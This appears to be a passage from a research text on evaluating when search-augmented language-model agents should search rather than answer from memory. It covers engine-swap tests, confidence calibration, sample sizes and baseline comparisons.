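Changing the search engine without retraining would show whether the agent considers how useful a search is likely to be. Suppose answering from memory is right half the time and c is 0.05. The agent should search if the engine makes it right 70% of the time, but answer from memory if the engine makes it right only 40% of the time. The agent can't tell how good the engine is before its first search, so a fair test would describe the engine in the prompt or let the agent see results from earlier questions.

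Some published tests have changed the source that the agent searches. Song and colleagues switched R1-Searcher++ to live Google results but reported only accuracy and search counts, which can't show whether the agent changed the right decisions about when to search. Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy web collection. The cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times its level with Wikipedia, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points. The models mostly responded to worse results by searching more.

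Finally, the agent should state a probability before giving each unsearched answer, so that evaluators can check whether the answers it calls 90% certain are right 90% of the time. The sample must be large enough to detect differences that matter. With 500 unsearched answers and a true error rate of 30%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about two points in either direction. Results also vary between training runs, so each method needs several runs. Each method should also be compared with an agent that skips the same number of searches at random.
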